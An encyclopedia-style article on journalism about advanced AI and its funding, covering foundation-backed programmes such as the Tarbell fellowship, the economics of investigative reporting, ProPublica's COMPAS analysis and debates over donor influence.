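# Journalism about transformative AI: its specialist reporters and who pays for them

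## What AI journalism is and who pays for it

AI journalism covers the companies that build artificial intelligence, the research behind it, the laws governments write for it, and its effects on the people who use it or compete with it for work. Most of it comes from the technology and business desks of general news organisations. A much smaller group of reporters works full time covering the most advanced systems and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Foundations pay for much of this smaller group's work. That funding has become a subject of public dispute because some of the foundations hold firm views on how dangerous the technology is.

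Specialists often call their subject transformative AI, a term that came from a donor. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for future AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was then leading Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, wrote that most people took the phrase too lightly because they heard something like the "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a far smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show the scale he meant, and the jump after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of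 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that an AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs might qualify, but that it is far from obvious what would make the resulting change "comparable" to the industrial revolution.

Reporting on AI is easy to confuse with using AI to report. NPR, the American public radio network, does both, and its public editor, Kelly McBride, discussed the two in NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026). NPR distributes *Machine Gods*, a show about the AI industry. Its staff may also use AI to transcribe interviews or search very large sets of documents, but not to write or edit stories or to generate a voice. Funds with "AI" and "journalism" in their titles often pay for AI tools rather than reporting on AI. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft backed a $10 million programme at the Lenfest Institute, a supporter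 of local news. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024), the Philadelphia Inquirer used its share to build a conversational search of its archives, and the Seattle Times used its share to work on advertising analytics.

Company communications and advocacy are also close to AI journalism. *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Anthropic's communications team had tripled over several years to about 80 people. What such teams publish can be accurate and well written, but it has a different purpose from journalism. The *Membership Standards* of the Institute for Nonprofit News, a network of about 500 American nonprofit newsrooms, distinguish "cause communications", which set out to persuade, from news, which leaves readers to reach their own position.

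AI journalism varies mainly in its speed and its readers. Breaking news is the fastest kind. On October 4, 2026, Semafor's media editor was first to report that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds and trains reporters on AI, would give newsrooms $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Explainers make technical subjects understandable. Le Monde published one around the 2025 Paris AI summit on how to evaluate the safety of AI models, and the Tarbell Center lists it among the projects it supported.

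Accountability reporting checks whether powerful institutions do what they say and what they are obliged to do. During the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely examined claims about the bill by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, told Filan that the claims were very misleading. Policy reporting for professionals serves people who need the news to do their jobs. The best-known example is Politico Pro, which Politico staffs with a dedicated reporting team and sells with tools for tracking bills and regulations.

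### Why the market supplies little of it

The economist James T. Hamilton, who teaches journalism at Stanford, has explained why newspapers produce fewer investigations than society would want. An investigation is original work, so the outlet bears a fixed cost before anyone reads it. It also concerns something that somebody wants to keep secret, and uncovering it takes more time and money, he told ProMarket. Newspaper investigations in one large set of American prize entries took six months on average, he told the American Press Institute. American copyright law does not protect facts, so rivals can use the findings once they are published. Hamilton told Rolnik that a rival can rework six months of digging within five minutes.

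The benefits, meanwhile, go to people who never paid. Hamilton's clearest case is a Washington Post series on police shootings, which cost about $400,000. The police chief credited the series for a change of policy and spent $4 million on training, and fatal shootings fell from about twelve a year to four. Hamilton values the eight lives at $9 million each, the figure the US government's budget office uses:

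(8 × $9 million − $4 million) ÷ $0.4 million = $170 of net benefit per dollar spent.

He gives $143 in one interview and about $150 in another, presumably because these inputs are rounded. The people who avoided being shot did not pay for that benefit by subscribing.

These are best cases rather than average returns on reporting, because Hamilton picked investigations that changed policy. Among prize entries from small newspapers, only 11% led to further investigations by others, and 3% to government hearings. The figures for Hamilton's cases still support the narrower point that an outlet can create a great deal of value and collect almost none of it.

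Expertise makes AI reporting even more expensive. In May 2025, the median American reporter earned $62,200, the median public relations specialist $74,750, and the median technical writer, who explains complicated subjects, $90,390, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Business journalists earn more than most reporters, with a median of $85,000 in the survey behind the Reynolds Center's *Business journalists see pay rise in 2025, publications hiring* (2025). Newsrooms can't match the highest salaries AI companies offer. *Big Tech is shelling out up to $1 million for new hires* (Lake, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertised a job running product communications at $400,000, and OpenAI advertised two communications jobs at up to $430,000 plus equity. Many such jobs ask for more than ten years' experience, so it is fairer to compare their pay with a senior editor's than with the median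 reporter's. Even so, these companies might want to hire a journalist who understands AI well enough to question them.

Shortly before the 2024 American election, Hashim told Filan that there was already more news about AI than he would have expected, and that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal all had people covering it. He thought journalists were short of time and staff, mostly because of the news business's poor finances. The Tarbell Center adds that even a good technology desk will tend to put model releases and funding deals ahead of slower trends. Tarbell uses that claim to raise money, but it is also roughly what one would expect from Hamilton's account.

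Tarbell's second argument is that journalists are sceptical about transformative AI, which its 2025 fundraising appeal gives as one reason newsrooms will fail to cover the subject urgently enough. Hashim told Filan something similar, though he called the scepticism justified, given how often technologists have promised to change the world. The market-failure argument would support outside money for reporting on almost any complicated and important subject, but the argument from scepticism works only for someone who already thinks advanced AI may arrive soon and go badly. A critic can accept the first and reject the second, and much of the later dispute is about which one a donor is acting on.

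### Where the money comes from

General subscriptions and advertising still pay for most reporting, and few people subscribe. The main international survey, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report (2026), drew on almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets. One Man & His Blog (2026), covering the report's launch, puts the share who pay for online news at 17% globally and 10% in Britain. The University of Navarra's *Subscription, utility, and brand* (2026) gives an average of 15%, probably over a different set of countries. Advertising poses a problem specific to this beat, since the companies keenest to reach an audience interested in AI tend to sell AI. The hosts of *Machine Gods* read out advertisements themselves, including one for an AI security service, and NPR has sold sponsorships to companies including an AI app builder. McBride thinks this blurs the boundary between journalism and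 paid content. The hosts do tell listeners that one of them, Casey Newton, has a fiancé who works at Anthropic.

Policy professionals pay far more, because the information makes them better at their jobs. A base subscription to Politico Pro cost between $12,000 and $15,000 in early 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some years earlier, Digiday reported that Pro brought in half of Politico's revenue from about 20,000 of its 30 million monthly visitors. Hamilton sees the same pattern in requests for government records at the federal agencies he studied, where requests from local newspapers fell by half while those from Bloomberg and niche outlets rose by 40%. Detailed reporting on Washington survives, but largely for people who work to influence it. These customers can also become a liability. In February 2025 President Trump suggested that government payments to news organisations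 were a "payoff" for favourable stories. Fortune (2025) reported that the federal money Politico received, more than $16 million by one executive's count, was for subscriptions.

A newsletter funded by its readers needs neither advertisers nor a large staff. Newton founded one, Platformer, and in NPR's (2026) announcement of *Machine Gods* he described a constant temptation to retreat behind a paywall or talk only to insiders. He was promoting a free show at the time, but the incentive is real. Reader funding also gives outlets an incentive to match their readers' values. At the Digital News Report launch, One Man & His Blog noted a strong signal that people pay to support outlets that share their values.

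Much of American nonprofit news depends on foundations. Grants made up about half of the 2024 revenue reported by members of the Institute for Nonprofit News, according to Poynter (2026). AI companies have also put money into news since 2023, for tools and other purposes.

### The donors

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, advocates and donors who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as its use in making biological weapons or a loss of human control over it. Much of its funding comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. The two movements overlap but are distinct. The biggest donor in the overlap is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI is one of several causes it has funded. Under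 Karnofsky, who left in 2024, it also made grants for pandemic control, criminal justice reform and farmed animal welfare, according to Podchaser's summary of his career.

The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving first among Tarbell's backers. It also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which both finance work on AI risk, along with the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and several family foundations. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how far Tarbell depends on any one of them. Tarbell also advertised its 2026 fellowship on the effective altruism movement's online forum, telling applicants that journalists can hold AI labs accountable and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Holding companies to account is part of any reporter's job, but generating interest in particular proposals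 sounds closer to advocacy. However, a line in a recruitment notice is poor evidence of what the fellows go on to write.

Humanity AI, a pooled fund backed by other foundations, is concerned with democratic institutions, workers' rights and education. It has announced more than $18 million in grants, and journalism is one of the fields it supports.

### Forms of support, and the rules around them

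Outside money reaches reporters in four main forms, including placement fellowships, reporting grants and residencies. In a placement fellowship, an outside body pays a reporter who works in a newsroom under its editors. A reporting grant covers the costs of one story or project. Tarbell's grants, in a round announced in June 2026, ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and could pay for the journalist's own time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). A residency gives an experienced journalist months to learn a subject or pursue one in depth. Hashim mentioned a resident who used one to switch from covering cryptocurrency to covering AI.

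An institutional grant supports a whole team, desk, series or outlet, and is larger than a grant for a single story. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reported that Tarbell gave $480,000 to *Machine Gods* and $250,000 to an NPR investigative team. The median outlet in the Institute for Nonprofit News' *Nonprofit news outlets faced headwinds in 2025* took in $525,000 in the whole year. A newsroom can lose a $5,000 story grant without much harm, but losing a grant that pays for a team is more serious, and a recipient may keep that in mind even if nobody mentions it.

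Newsrooms protect their independence with a firewall, a rule that keeps funders out of decisions about what to report and how. The standard American wording is in the Institute for Nonprofit News' *Sample Editorial Independence Policy*: "We maintain a firewall between news coverage decisions and sources of all revenue." A newsroom that adopts the policy keeps full authority over its content and gives donors "no right of review or influence." Under ProPublica's *Gift Acceptance Practices*, donors to the investigative newsroom may not dictate subjects or require approval before publication, and neither donors nor board members see stories in advance.

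Disclosure means telling readers about a funding tie that bears on a story. The Institute also expects its members to publicly name anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year, and to keep anonymous gifts to no more than about 15% of revenue. It reasonably trusts disclosure more than firewalls, because the public can't tell how well a firewall works. These standards bind only the Institute's members, so a commercial newspaper that hosts a fellow sets its own.

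Neither protection covers the choice of subject. Under the sample policy a newsroom "may consider donations to support the coverage of particular topics", provided it keeps control of the coverage. A donor who worries about advanced AI can therefore get more stories about it into the paper by paying for an AI reporter, without ever speaking to the editor. This is a selection effect, meaning influence that comes from choosing whom or what to fund, without any instruction. It could change which issues readers think are important, which researchers call agenda-setting. It could also change how stories present an issue, and so what readers think of it, which researchers call framing. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* reproduces the Institute's text almost word for word but omits the sentence allowing donations for particular topics, a category that includes every grant for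 AI reporting.

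## Before ChatGPT: company-led coverage and the first specialist reporters

In the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most news about AI began with a company announcement. The best early measurement is Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), which analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements or initiatives from industry, according to the Oxford Martin School's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The products included running shoes and sex robots. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of articles.

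Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. The press release gives the figure as a third of articles, but Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives it as a third of individual sources. His version fits better with the Reuters Institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which puts academics at about 17% of sources in the original study.

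These counts don't show that reporters were gullible, because a story about a product launch can be critical, and news about cars or phones probably follows manufacturers' announcements too. The evidence for gullibility comes from the team's reading of the articles, which often presented AI products as a competent answer to public problems such as cancer and rarely discussed whether something else would work better. Nielsen cites a Canadian study that found few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was positive and had an economic slant. These findings depend on judgement, but they agree a fair amount.

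Brennen cited cuts in specialist science and technology reporting as part of the background. Writing up an announcement costs a newsroom almost nothing, while checking it takes a specialist's time, so Hamilton's economics would predict roughly this mix. Among the British outlets, right-leaning ones gave more space to economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones gave more to discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy.

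### ProPublica tests a risk score

Two years before the British study, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) showed how a newsroom could check a system for itself. It examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The scores draw on 137 questions, none of them about race. The software's maker, Northpointe, keeps the calculations secret, so the reporters compared the predictions with what happened.

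ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to about 80,000 criminal records by name and birth date, and looked for a new arrest within two years, the period in Northpointe's own guide. When they checked 400 random cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted scores of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as higher risk.

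For the 6,150 black and white defendants with two years of records, ProPublica's counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

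ProPublica called the software biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe rejected this in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant. The company argued that the scores were equally accurate for both groups, and that ProPublica had ignored the difference in how often each group reoffended.

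Both sides were describing the same numbers, and some algebra shows how they fit together. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV the share of people with a higher-risk label who have a new arrest, and TPR the share of people with a new arrest who had the label. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for two groups, the group with the higher rearrest rate must have the higher false positive rate. In Broward County, the difference in rearrest rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged 72% of the black defendants who reoffended, against 52% of the white ones.

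Four months after the article, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a more general result. No scoring system can meet three conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. The first condition, calibration, is that a given score means the same probability of reoffending in both groups. The second is that people who reoffend get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend do too. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four teams had independently concluded that equal predictive value and equal errors were incompatible.

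That headline understates the room for compromise. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that a designer can build calibrated scores that produce equal error rates when a court applies one cutoff to everyone. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, had already reinterpreted the Broward scores so that errors fell equally on black and white defendants. Predictions stayed 59% correct for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so the label no longer meant the same thing for both groups.

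Other critics thought the statistics were bad. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. Neither objection weakens ProPublica's analysis much. Broward County did use the scales before trial, and when ProPublica counted only high scores, the racial gap in false positives grew to about threefold. Flores and colleagues had a stronger case against ProPublica's separate claim that high scores predicted differently by race, which rested on a borderline result (p = 0.0574) from a sample of more than 10,000 people.

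The reporters' clearest mistake was to apply their two-year cutoff to people who didn't reoffend but not to people who did. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported this three years later. The mistake gave the data over 40% too many reoffenders and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The re-arrest rates in the table are therefore too high, but Barenstein found little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

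ProPublica's central finding about errors has held up. Its use of the word "biased" is more debatable, because it relies on one reasonable definition of fairness and ignores another that conflicts with it. Researchers worked out this conflict partly by analysing data that ProPublica had published. Few newsrooms had given their critics that much data. ProPublica also disclosed in the article that one of its funders, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, had developed a different risk tool. Broward County did not change how it used the scores.

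### The Markup turns the method into a newsroom

Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, two of the reporters behind *Machine Bias*, left to build an organisation around this kind of work, The Markup, which they founded with Sue Gardner, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation. The Markup (2018) announced $20 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-advertising site craigslist, $2 million from the Knight Foundation, and further support from the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a fund and research project at Harvard and MIT, had provided the first money, $750,000, while the founders were still planning, according to its *AI Initiative Incubates The Markup, a New Investigative Journalism Venture*.

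These donors also had views. The initiative wanted investigations that would expose harm from machine learning so that society could respond. Christine Schmidt reported for Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the news business, that the founders promised journalism that "reveals the societal harms of technology". The donors' money therefore had a selection effect, like the one critics later attributed to donors worried about advanced AI.

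The launch nearly failed. Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who's watching big tech?* (2020) recounts how Gardner and Larson forced Angwin out months before the planned launch, and the editorial staff resigned in protest. Some accused Gardner of wanting the outlet to advocate against technology, and the two sides traded accusations about management. Newmark, who had given most of the money, promised to look into the dispute. Angwin and her team returned, and Gardner and Larson left.

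The Markup finally opened in February 2020 with a newsroom of 19 people. Its reporters collect or build a dataset to test a hypothesis. They then invite outside experts, and the company or agency under investigation, to find errors, and publish as much of the data, code and method as they safely can. The opening story examined how Allstate set car insurance prices in Maryland, and concluded that its formula would have charged big spenders even more. The reporters had sent Allstate their analysis and code three months earlier, and the company raised no specific objection to the statistics.

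The method also makes gaps in the data visible. When Emmanuel Martinez investigated bias in mortgage approvals, he couldn't get applicants' credit scores because the government doesn't release them. He listed this as a limitation, and three federal agencies still cited the analysis when they announced a plan against mortgage discrimination, according to The Markup (2023). Such work is slow and needs programmers as well as reporters. The Markup also refused to track its readers, which ruled out almost all digital advertising and left it dependent on donations.

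In April 2024 CalMatters, a nonprofit that covers California politics, acquired The Markup. CalMatters had 72 employees and about $12.5 million in philanthropic funding, while The Markup had 28 employees and about $5 million, according to Axios' *California news nonprofit CalMatters acquires tech news nonprofit The Markup* (2024). The deal involved no payment or layoffs. CalMatters had already hired Khari Johnson, who has covered AI since 2016. He began by covering consumer products and shifted towards covering people harmed by AI, according to KVPR's *Khari Johnson / CalMatters*.

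The combined newsroom still investigates systems in everyday use. In March 2026, The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) reported on community college chatbots that students say often give wrong answers. CalMatters had questioned California's 2025 statement that its agencies used no high-risk automated systems. A year later the state admitted to using six, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). One was COMPAS, which the state's prisons had used for at least a decade. State officials attributed the new answer to a more thorough survey, so it isn't clear how much the reporting contributed.

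The Pulitzer Center, a Washington nonprofit that funds journalism and is separate from the Pulitzer Prizes, supported reporters at many outlets. Fellows of its AI Accountability Network, launched in 2022, investigate how governments and companies use predictive and surveillance technology in areas such as policing, welfare and hiring. The center later added the AI Spotlight Series, which trains journalists who don't specialize in AI to cover it. The technology reporter Karen Hao helped design the series.

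### Future Perfect and severe risk

Three weeks after The Markup's founders announced their plans, the American news site Vox opened Future Perfect, a section that would cover the world's most important problems from the perspective of effective altruism. In *Future Perfect*, a talk about the section's first year, Kelsey Piper recalls hearing of the idea at an effective altruism conference in 2018, where the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews was telling people about a new grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Nieman Lab (2018) reported that the grant was for $380,000 over 14 months. Piper, Matthews and Abby Higgins wrote for the section, which also had a newsletter and a podcast.

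AI was only a small part of what Future Perfect covered. Its launch stories included an interview with Bill Gates, a piece on epidemics and another on ways out of extreme poverty. But the section gave severe AI risk a regular place in a general news outlet. In *Vox's Future Perfect is hiring*, Piper (2021) named her coverage of the case for catastrophic AI risk among the stories she was proudest of, along with work on malaria vaccines and plant-based meat.

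Rockefeller is a general foundation rather than an AI safety donor. It gave the section "very little editorial direction", according to 80,000 Hours' *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation within effective altruism, so it was a friendly interviewer. Later donors had narrower interests. EA Forum's *Future Perfect* lists James McClave, the BEMC Foundation and Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. By August 2022 the team had grown to nine.

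The section's closeness to the movement came from its staff and its remit as much as its funding. Piper announced the launch on the movement's online forum in *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world*, where she considered whether the publicity would be good for effective altruism. More people could bring energy and influence, she wrote, but ideas might get watered down, and newcomers might make poor career choices if the movement grew too fast. A political reporter who worried in public about how fast a party should grow would face questions about independence. But Vox was open about the section's perspective, so readers could allow for it.

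### Present harms and future risks

By the time ChatGPT appeared, specialist reporting on AI had two traditions. ProPublica, The Markup and the Pulitzer Center's fellows reported mainly on systems already in use and the people those systems had hurt. Future Perfect also reported on what much more capable systems might do. Donors had given far more to the first tradition. The Markup raised about $23 million for its launch, some 60 times Future Perfect's first grant, though both outlets covered much besides AI.

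People in each tradition thought the other's stories could leave out something important. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that reporting on possible extinction draws attention away from discrimination, inequality and the energy and water that AI consumes. Future Perfect's supporters complained more about ordinary news than about investigations like ProPublica's. 80,000 Hours says competition pushes newsrooms towards political stories that take a few hours to produce and attract clicks, so they give less coverage to subjects such as existential risk.

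The disagreement is partly about evidence. ProPublica needed thousands of scores and two years of arrest records to test COMPAS, and no such data exists for a system that nobody has built. Reporters covering future risks have to rely more on experts' arguments, forecasts and laboratory tests, which are harder for readers to check than a published dataset. Such stories therefore call for caution, but the lack of outcome data is a poor reason to avoid them, because data on a catastrophe would be available only after it had happened.

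It is less clear that either kind of story crowded out the other. Nielsen repeats Weiss-Blatt's argument without measuring the effect, and he reads the research as showing that industry news dominated both. If he is right, reporters covering biased risk scores and reporters covering future catastrophes were both competing mostly with news of product launches.

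## 2022 to 2025: a fellowship to train reporters on advanced AI

The Tarbell Fellowship, which now places AI reporters at newsrooms such as Time and Bloomberg, began with a broader focus than AI. In 2022 Training for Good, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, offered early-career journalists a year of support to cover "important topics such as global poverty and existential risks" (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). Applications closed on October 9, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out. The mix of causes resembled that of Future Perfect, which also came out of effective altruism. Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit that helps people start charities, had incubated Training for Good in 2021.

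More than 950 people applied to the Tarbell Fellowship for 2023, and seven got places. By that autumn, three of the seven were at Time, one was at Coda, and another was freelancing with the New Yorker, according to the fellowship's call for its second class. The fellowship had dropped poverty as a subject by then, and the organisers wanted journalists who would cover AI.

ChatGPT probably explains much of the change, but Open Philanthropy, the fellowship's main donor, also cared about AI. It gave Training for Good $575,000 for the fellowship and classed the grant under growing the community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks. Cillian Crosson, who co-founded Training for Good, now runs the Tarbell Center, which has become a separate charity.

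### How the fellowship works

Selection takes about six months. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, applications for the class that starts in June 2027 closed on November 22, 2026. Applicants do a work test in December or January, then an interview with Tarbell, and then interviews with newsrooms in February and March. Applicants to earlier classes filled in a form that took about an hour, with a CV, short essays and one to three writing samples. Tarbell told applicants for 2024 that it would put potential ahead of experience and that they didn't need to have worked in a newsroom, but that it wanted people with a deep interest in AI.

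Tarbell interviews applicants before editors do, so editors can turn down anyone they don't want but choose only among people Tarbell has already approved. This selection effect matters for the later argument about donors.

Tarbell has changed the pay and the training several times:

| Class starting | Stipend | Training | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Up to $50,000 | Expert speakers and mentoring | Two weeks in Oxford |
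| March 2024 | $35,000 to $50,000 | Eight weeks, about ten hours a week | Two weeks in Oxford |
| June 2025 | Up to $50,000, later $70,000 | Ten weeks | One week in San Francisco |
| June 2026 | $60,000 to $80,000; senior fellows $90,000 to $110,000 | Ten weeks | One week in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| June 2027 | $75,000 to $120,000; senior fellows $115,000 to $135,000 | About nine weeks, full-time | One week |

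The training covers both AI and journalism, because some fellows arrive knowing a lot about one and little about the other. In 2024 it was a remote study group on AI governance and the technical basics. It is now a full-time remote course with guest lectures and graded assignments. Fellows then meet in person for a summit of talks, workshops and networking, and Tarbell pays for their travel and accommodation.

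The placement runs for nine months, from September to May, and the host newsroom's editors direct the fellow's work. The hosts that the Tarbell Fellowship announced for 2025 ranged from the Los Angeles Times, The Verge and the South China Morning Post to small specialist publications such as ChinaTalk and Understanding AI. The job depends a good deal on the host. A fellow at Lawfare, which covers national security law, could expect to write long technical explainers, while a fellow at The Information, a technology news site, would do more breaking news. The Guardian, Bloomberg and NBC News also took fellows that year, and Tarbell's partners now include NPR, CBS News and USA Today.

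A $50,000 stipend over nine months equals about $67,000 a year, slightly more than the median American reporter earned in May 2025. The bottom of the 2024 range equaled about $47,000 a year. Pay has since risen quickly, and the lowest salary for the 2027 class is well above the median. Senior fellows with at least seven years' experience can earn up to $135,000, according to both Tarbell and Roush (2026), *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open*. The higher pay should help Tarbell recruit people who could otherwise work for AI companies. It may also make fellows harder to keep, since a newsroom that hires one has to take over a salary that someone else has been covering.

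Tarbell can postpone that problem by paying for longer, but then the newsroom and the reporter also depend on it for longer. In 2025 it was open to funding extensions of up to 24 months if both the fellow and the newsroom wanted one, and it now offers a possible extra year.

The class grew from seven fellows in 2023 to 16 in 2025, and the Tarbell Center planned to take 20 in 2026, including five senior fellows. The best figure on what fellows do afterwards comes from Tarbell's September 2025 appeal to donors, in which it reported that 42% of those who had finished a full-time fellowship had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had extensions paid for by Tarbell, or had left journalism. The fellowship had made only 25 placements by then and the 2025 class had just begun, so the percentage probably describes fewer than twenty people. There is also no comparison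 group, and people who beat hundreds of other applicants have a fair chance of finding a journalism job without the fellowship.

### Reporting grants and residencies

Tarbell also pays for individual stories by journalists who don't need a year of training. Its grants initially ranged from $1,000 to $15,000, and by January 2026 the maximum had risen to $20,000 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*). Staff reporters and freelancers anywhere in the world can apply, alone or in teams, with up to three pitches. Applicants don't need a background in AI. Recipients can spend the money on travel, data, software or their own time.

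Applicants don't need an outlet to apply, but in 2025 Tarbell required a letter of interest from an editor before it paid out, according to GFMD's *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*. The outlet also had to be able to accept grant funding for stories. Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* reports that Tarbell aimed to decide within four weeks of the deadline in the round that closed in July 2026.

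Creative Writing News, a site that lists opportunities for writers, gives four selection criteria:

- Impact: the story should help the public understand AI's risks, opportunities and effects on society.
- Reach: it does better if an established outlet with a large audience is likely to publish it.
- Experience: the applicant should have done similar reporting before.
- Feasibility: the budget and the reporting plan should be realistic.

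The reach criterion partly conflicts with Tarbell's aim of funding stories that would otherwise go unreported, which it promised donors in an earlier appeal, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*. A story that a big newspaper wants, from a reporter who has done similar work, is more likely than most to get written without a grant. The grants probably add most when an editor wants a story but can't afford the reporting time. Hamilton's account of investigations suggests that this happens often.

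By September 2025 Tarbell had funded more than 25 projects, including MIT Technology Review's package on AI and energy and an investigation of the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico. Tarbell planned to give out $350,000 in grants that year and hoped to reach $800,000 in 2026.

Tarbell's residents can report, learn about AI or plan a new publication. Tarbell had taken on three residents by September 2025. Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent at the New York Times, spent six months researching AI and possible journalism projects before joining Bloomberg as an editor. Yi-Ling Liu, previously China editor at Rest of World, covered AI in China. Shakeel Hashim came from The Economist, and his residency turned into a permanent job running Transformer. Tarbell wanted to support eight residents a year by 2027,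 for six to twelve months each.

### The argument for funding journalism

Tarbell's staff have explained their reasoning most fully on effective altruism's online forum, where readers tend to ask what a donation will change. In early 2025 a new staff member argued there, in a personal capacity, that reporting could help in several ways. Journalists can find problems in a law while politicians are still writing it. For example, Euractiv's coverage of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act may have helped persuade policymakers to include general-purpose models. Journalists can also expose harm, as when 404 Media reported that an AI platform was generating images that might count as child sexual abuse material, and a cloud computing company then stopped working with the platform.

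The staff member's third example was a Financial Times essay by the investor Ian Hogarth on the race to build "god-like AI", which reportedly helped create the political will for the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The last was Vox's investigation of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, which the company promptly changed.

The examples vary in strength. The 404 Media and Vox stories each drew a quick, visible response from a company. The claim about Euractiv rests on anecdotes Tarbell had heard, as the staff member acknowledged. Hogarth's essay is an odd example for a journalism programme, because he was an investor arguing for a position, and he later chaired the taskforce. Even the good examples show only that reporting on AI can matter, not that a fellowship leads to more such stories.

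In its September 2025 appeal, Tarbell tied the argument more closely to AI safety. Without regulation, reporters may have to check whether AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments. They can also expose lobbying. Tarbell's most distinctive claim was that a reporter who understands the research is more likely to recognise a "warning shot", an early incident that gives evidence of a more serious danger, and to tell policymakers how worried they should be. This is a good reason for technical training, because the reporter has to avoid both exaggerating a harmless test result and missing an alarming one.

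Staff called AI journalism neglected partly because few people did it. Hashim estimated in early 2025 that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full time and roughly 100 part time, not counting Tarbell's fellows. Tarbell had also published a looser estimate of a few dozen full-time reporters. These are guesses, and they depend on who counts as an AI reporter. But if Hashim was roughly right, the 16 fellows of 2025 were a large addition to the field. That makes the fellowship look effective to donors, and also makes it relevant to concerns about their influence.

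AI journalism was also neglected as a career, because most people who worried about advanced AI had gone into technical research or policy and few had considered journalism. The staff member wrote that grantmakers had come to value one more AI journalist above one more researcher in either field. They were comparing careers by how much they reduce risk, which is normal in effective altruism but would make many editors uneasy.

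### Journalism and advocacy

Tarbell's staff saw the problem. The early 2025 post said that journalism starts with questions, and that people who mainly wanted to broadcast conclusions should probably do something else. That October, Sawyer Bernath, Tarbell's operations director, wrote in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (2025) that he thought AI might cause human extinction and that he based his career decisions on this belief. He also wrote that Tarbell was not an advocacy organisation and often funded reporting that its staff disagreed with or considered less important. Crosson had asked for Bernath's post but hadn't reviewed it.

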